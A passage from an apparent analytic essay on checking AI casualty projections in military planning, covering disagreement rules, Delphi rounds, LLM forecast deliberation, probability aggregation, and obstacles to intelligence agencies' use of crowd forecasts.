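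Berger and colleagues applied the rule to existing human and machine answers in six datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. It was more accurate than the three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in every dataset. When the machine is clearly better than the people, a second person overrules too many of its correct answers. If the machine in the example were right 90 percent of the time, the rule would be right only 86.8 percent of the time. A headquarters that wants a human to approve every decision may accept that loss, but the results don't support using the rule to improve on a machine that is already more accurate than the people.

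Casualty estimates also need a rule for what counts as a disagreement, because two numbers almost never match. Calling the second officer whenever the estimates differ by more than, say, 30 percent makes more sense than asking whether losses will exceed 1,000, although nobody appears to have tested it. With the 1,000 cutoff, estimates of 950 and 1,050 would count as a disagreement, while 100 and 950 would not. In the datasets, the second person answered without knowing about any dispute, whereas an officer who sees both figures before answering would have two anchors.

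The greatest weakness is that the officer's and the machine's estimates can match when both are wrong. If both are based on the same outdated artillery count, they will probably match, and nobody will call the second officer.

### Delphi rounds and statistical aggregation

The Delphi method, which RAND developed during the early Cold War, lets experts learn from each other without the pressure of a meeting. Each expert sends a coordinator an estimate with reasons. The coordinator circulates these without names, and the experts revise their answers. After one or more rounds, the coordinator takes the median or average.

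Suppose five officers estimate 1,200, 1,500, 1,600, 1,700 and 3,000 casualties, and only the officer who wrote 3,000 knows about new minefields. If the coordinator circulates only the numbers, that officer may lower the estimate toward the median of 1,600, and the group will lose its best information. If the coordinator also circulates the reasons, the other four can raise their estimates. Removing names makes it harder to defer to rank, and collecting first estimates separately prevents an early speaker from anchoring the rest. The coordinator has to leave the machine's projection out of the first round, or all five may start from it.

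Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, cite several studies in which structured exchanges made human forecasters more accurate or better calibrated, sometimes even when the experts all had the same background material. In their own test on 202 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast separately, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised once. When all three had the same information, their log loss, a penalty that is heaviest for confident errors, fell by about 4 percent. Three copies of one model gained nothing from the same exchange, as one would expect from the averaging formula when errors are nearly identical.

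Statistical aggregation can improve estimates without further discussion. The British analysts gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that added up to 100. For example, probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent become 15, 25, 35 and 25 percent. This cut the average error by 35 percent, and averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people, so a small intelligence section could get much of it.

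Part of that gain has little to do with expertise, because averaging pulls extreme values toward the middle. It reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the four tribes, and it did not improve the ranking in the random answers. The ranking may matter more than the exact percentages to a commander choosing which of four enemy routes to block.

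### Evidence, time and the cost when the machine is right

The times in the table are rough estimates for checking one casualty projection.

| Procedure | Evidence | Time | Effect when the machine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human estimate first | Several experiments, mostly on choices rather than quantities | An hour or more of one officer's work | Small average loss in Yan's study, but people may underuse a good figure |
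| Reasons against the figure | One small experiment with car experts and a smaller one with students | A few minutes | Can push the estimate away from the right answer |
| Average of several AI models | Mathematics and measured error correlations | Minutes | Little change if the other models are as accurate, otherwise a loss |
| Second officer on disagreement | Reanalysis of six datasets | One officer's work, sometimes two | The second officer may overrule a correct answer |
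| Delphi rounds | Studies of human forecasters and one test on AI models | Hours to days | Depends on whether the experts' reasons support the figure |

An independent estimate is easiest to fit in early in planning, before the program has produced anything. If the projection is already on the slide and the commander must decide in ten minutes, the staff can still ask what the program left out. They could also run a second AI model in that time, but its agreement would add little support for the projection.

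### Why American agencies made little use of crowd forecasts

American intelligence agencies have already had access to many rival estimates. In 2010, IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a prediction market on the government's classified network, where officials traded points on the outcomes of world events. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market before its funding ended in 2020. IARPA also funded the tournament that produced the superforecasters, and the tournament's forecasts were even more accurate than the market's.

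For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these projects. Sixty percent cited bureaucratic politics as an obstacle. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA, a research agency. Some interviewees thought that analysts disliked a system that gave junior staff the same say as senior staff, or feared a permanent record of their errors.

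Fifty-six percent pointed to decision-makers' lack of interest. One said that most major choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 percent. This is a fair objection to many forecasts, but it would not apply to a commander who will cancel a crossing if the chance of losing a battalion exceeds 5 percent. Forty-eight percent said that too few people knew how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent mentioned difficulty of use, and only 8 percent mentioned a lack of transparency, so better software alone would probably not have saved the market.

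The interviewees were not a representative sample, and their views may not explain what agencies have done since 2022. Many thought that a single senior official asking to see the crowd's forecast would do more to encourage its use than further proof of its accuracy. Sixty percent supported requiring analysts to cite such forecasts and explain any disagreement, while opponents warned that analysts would treat the rule as a formality.
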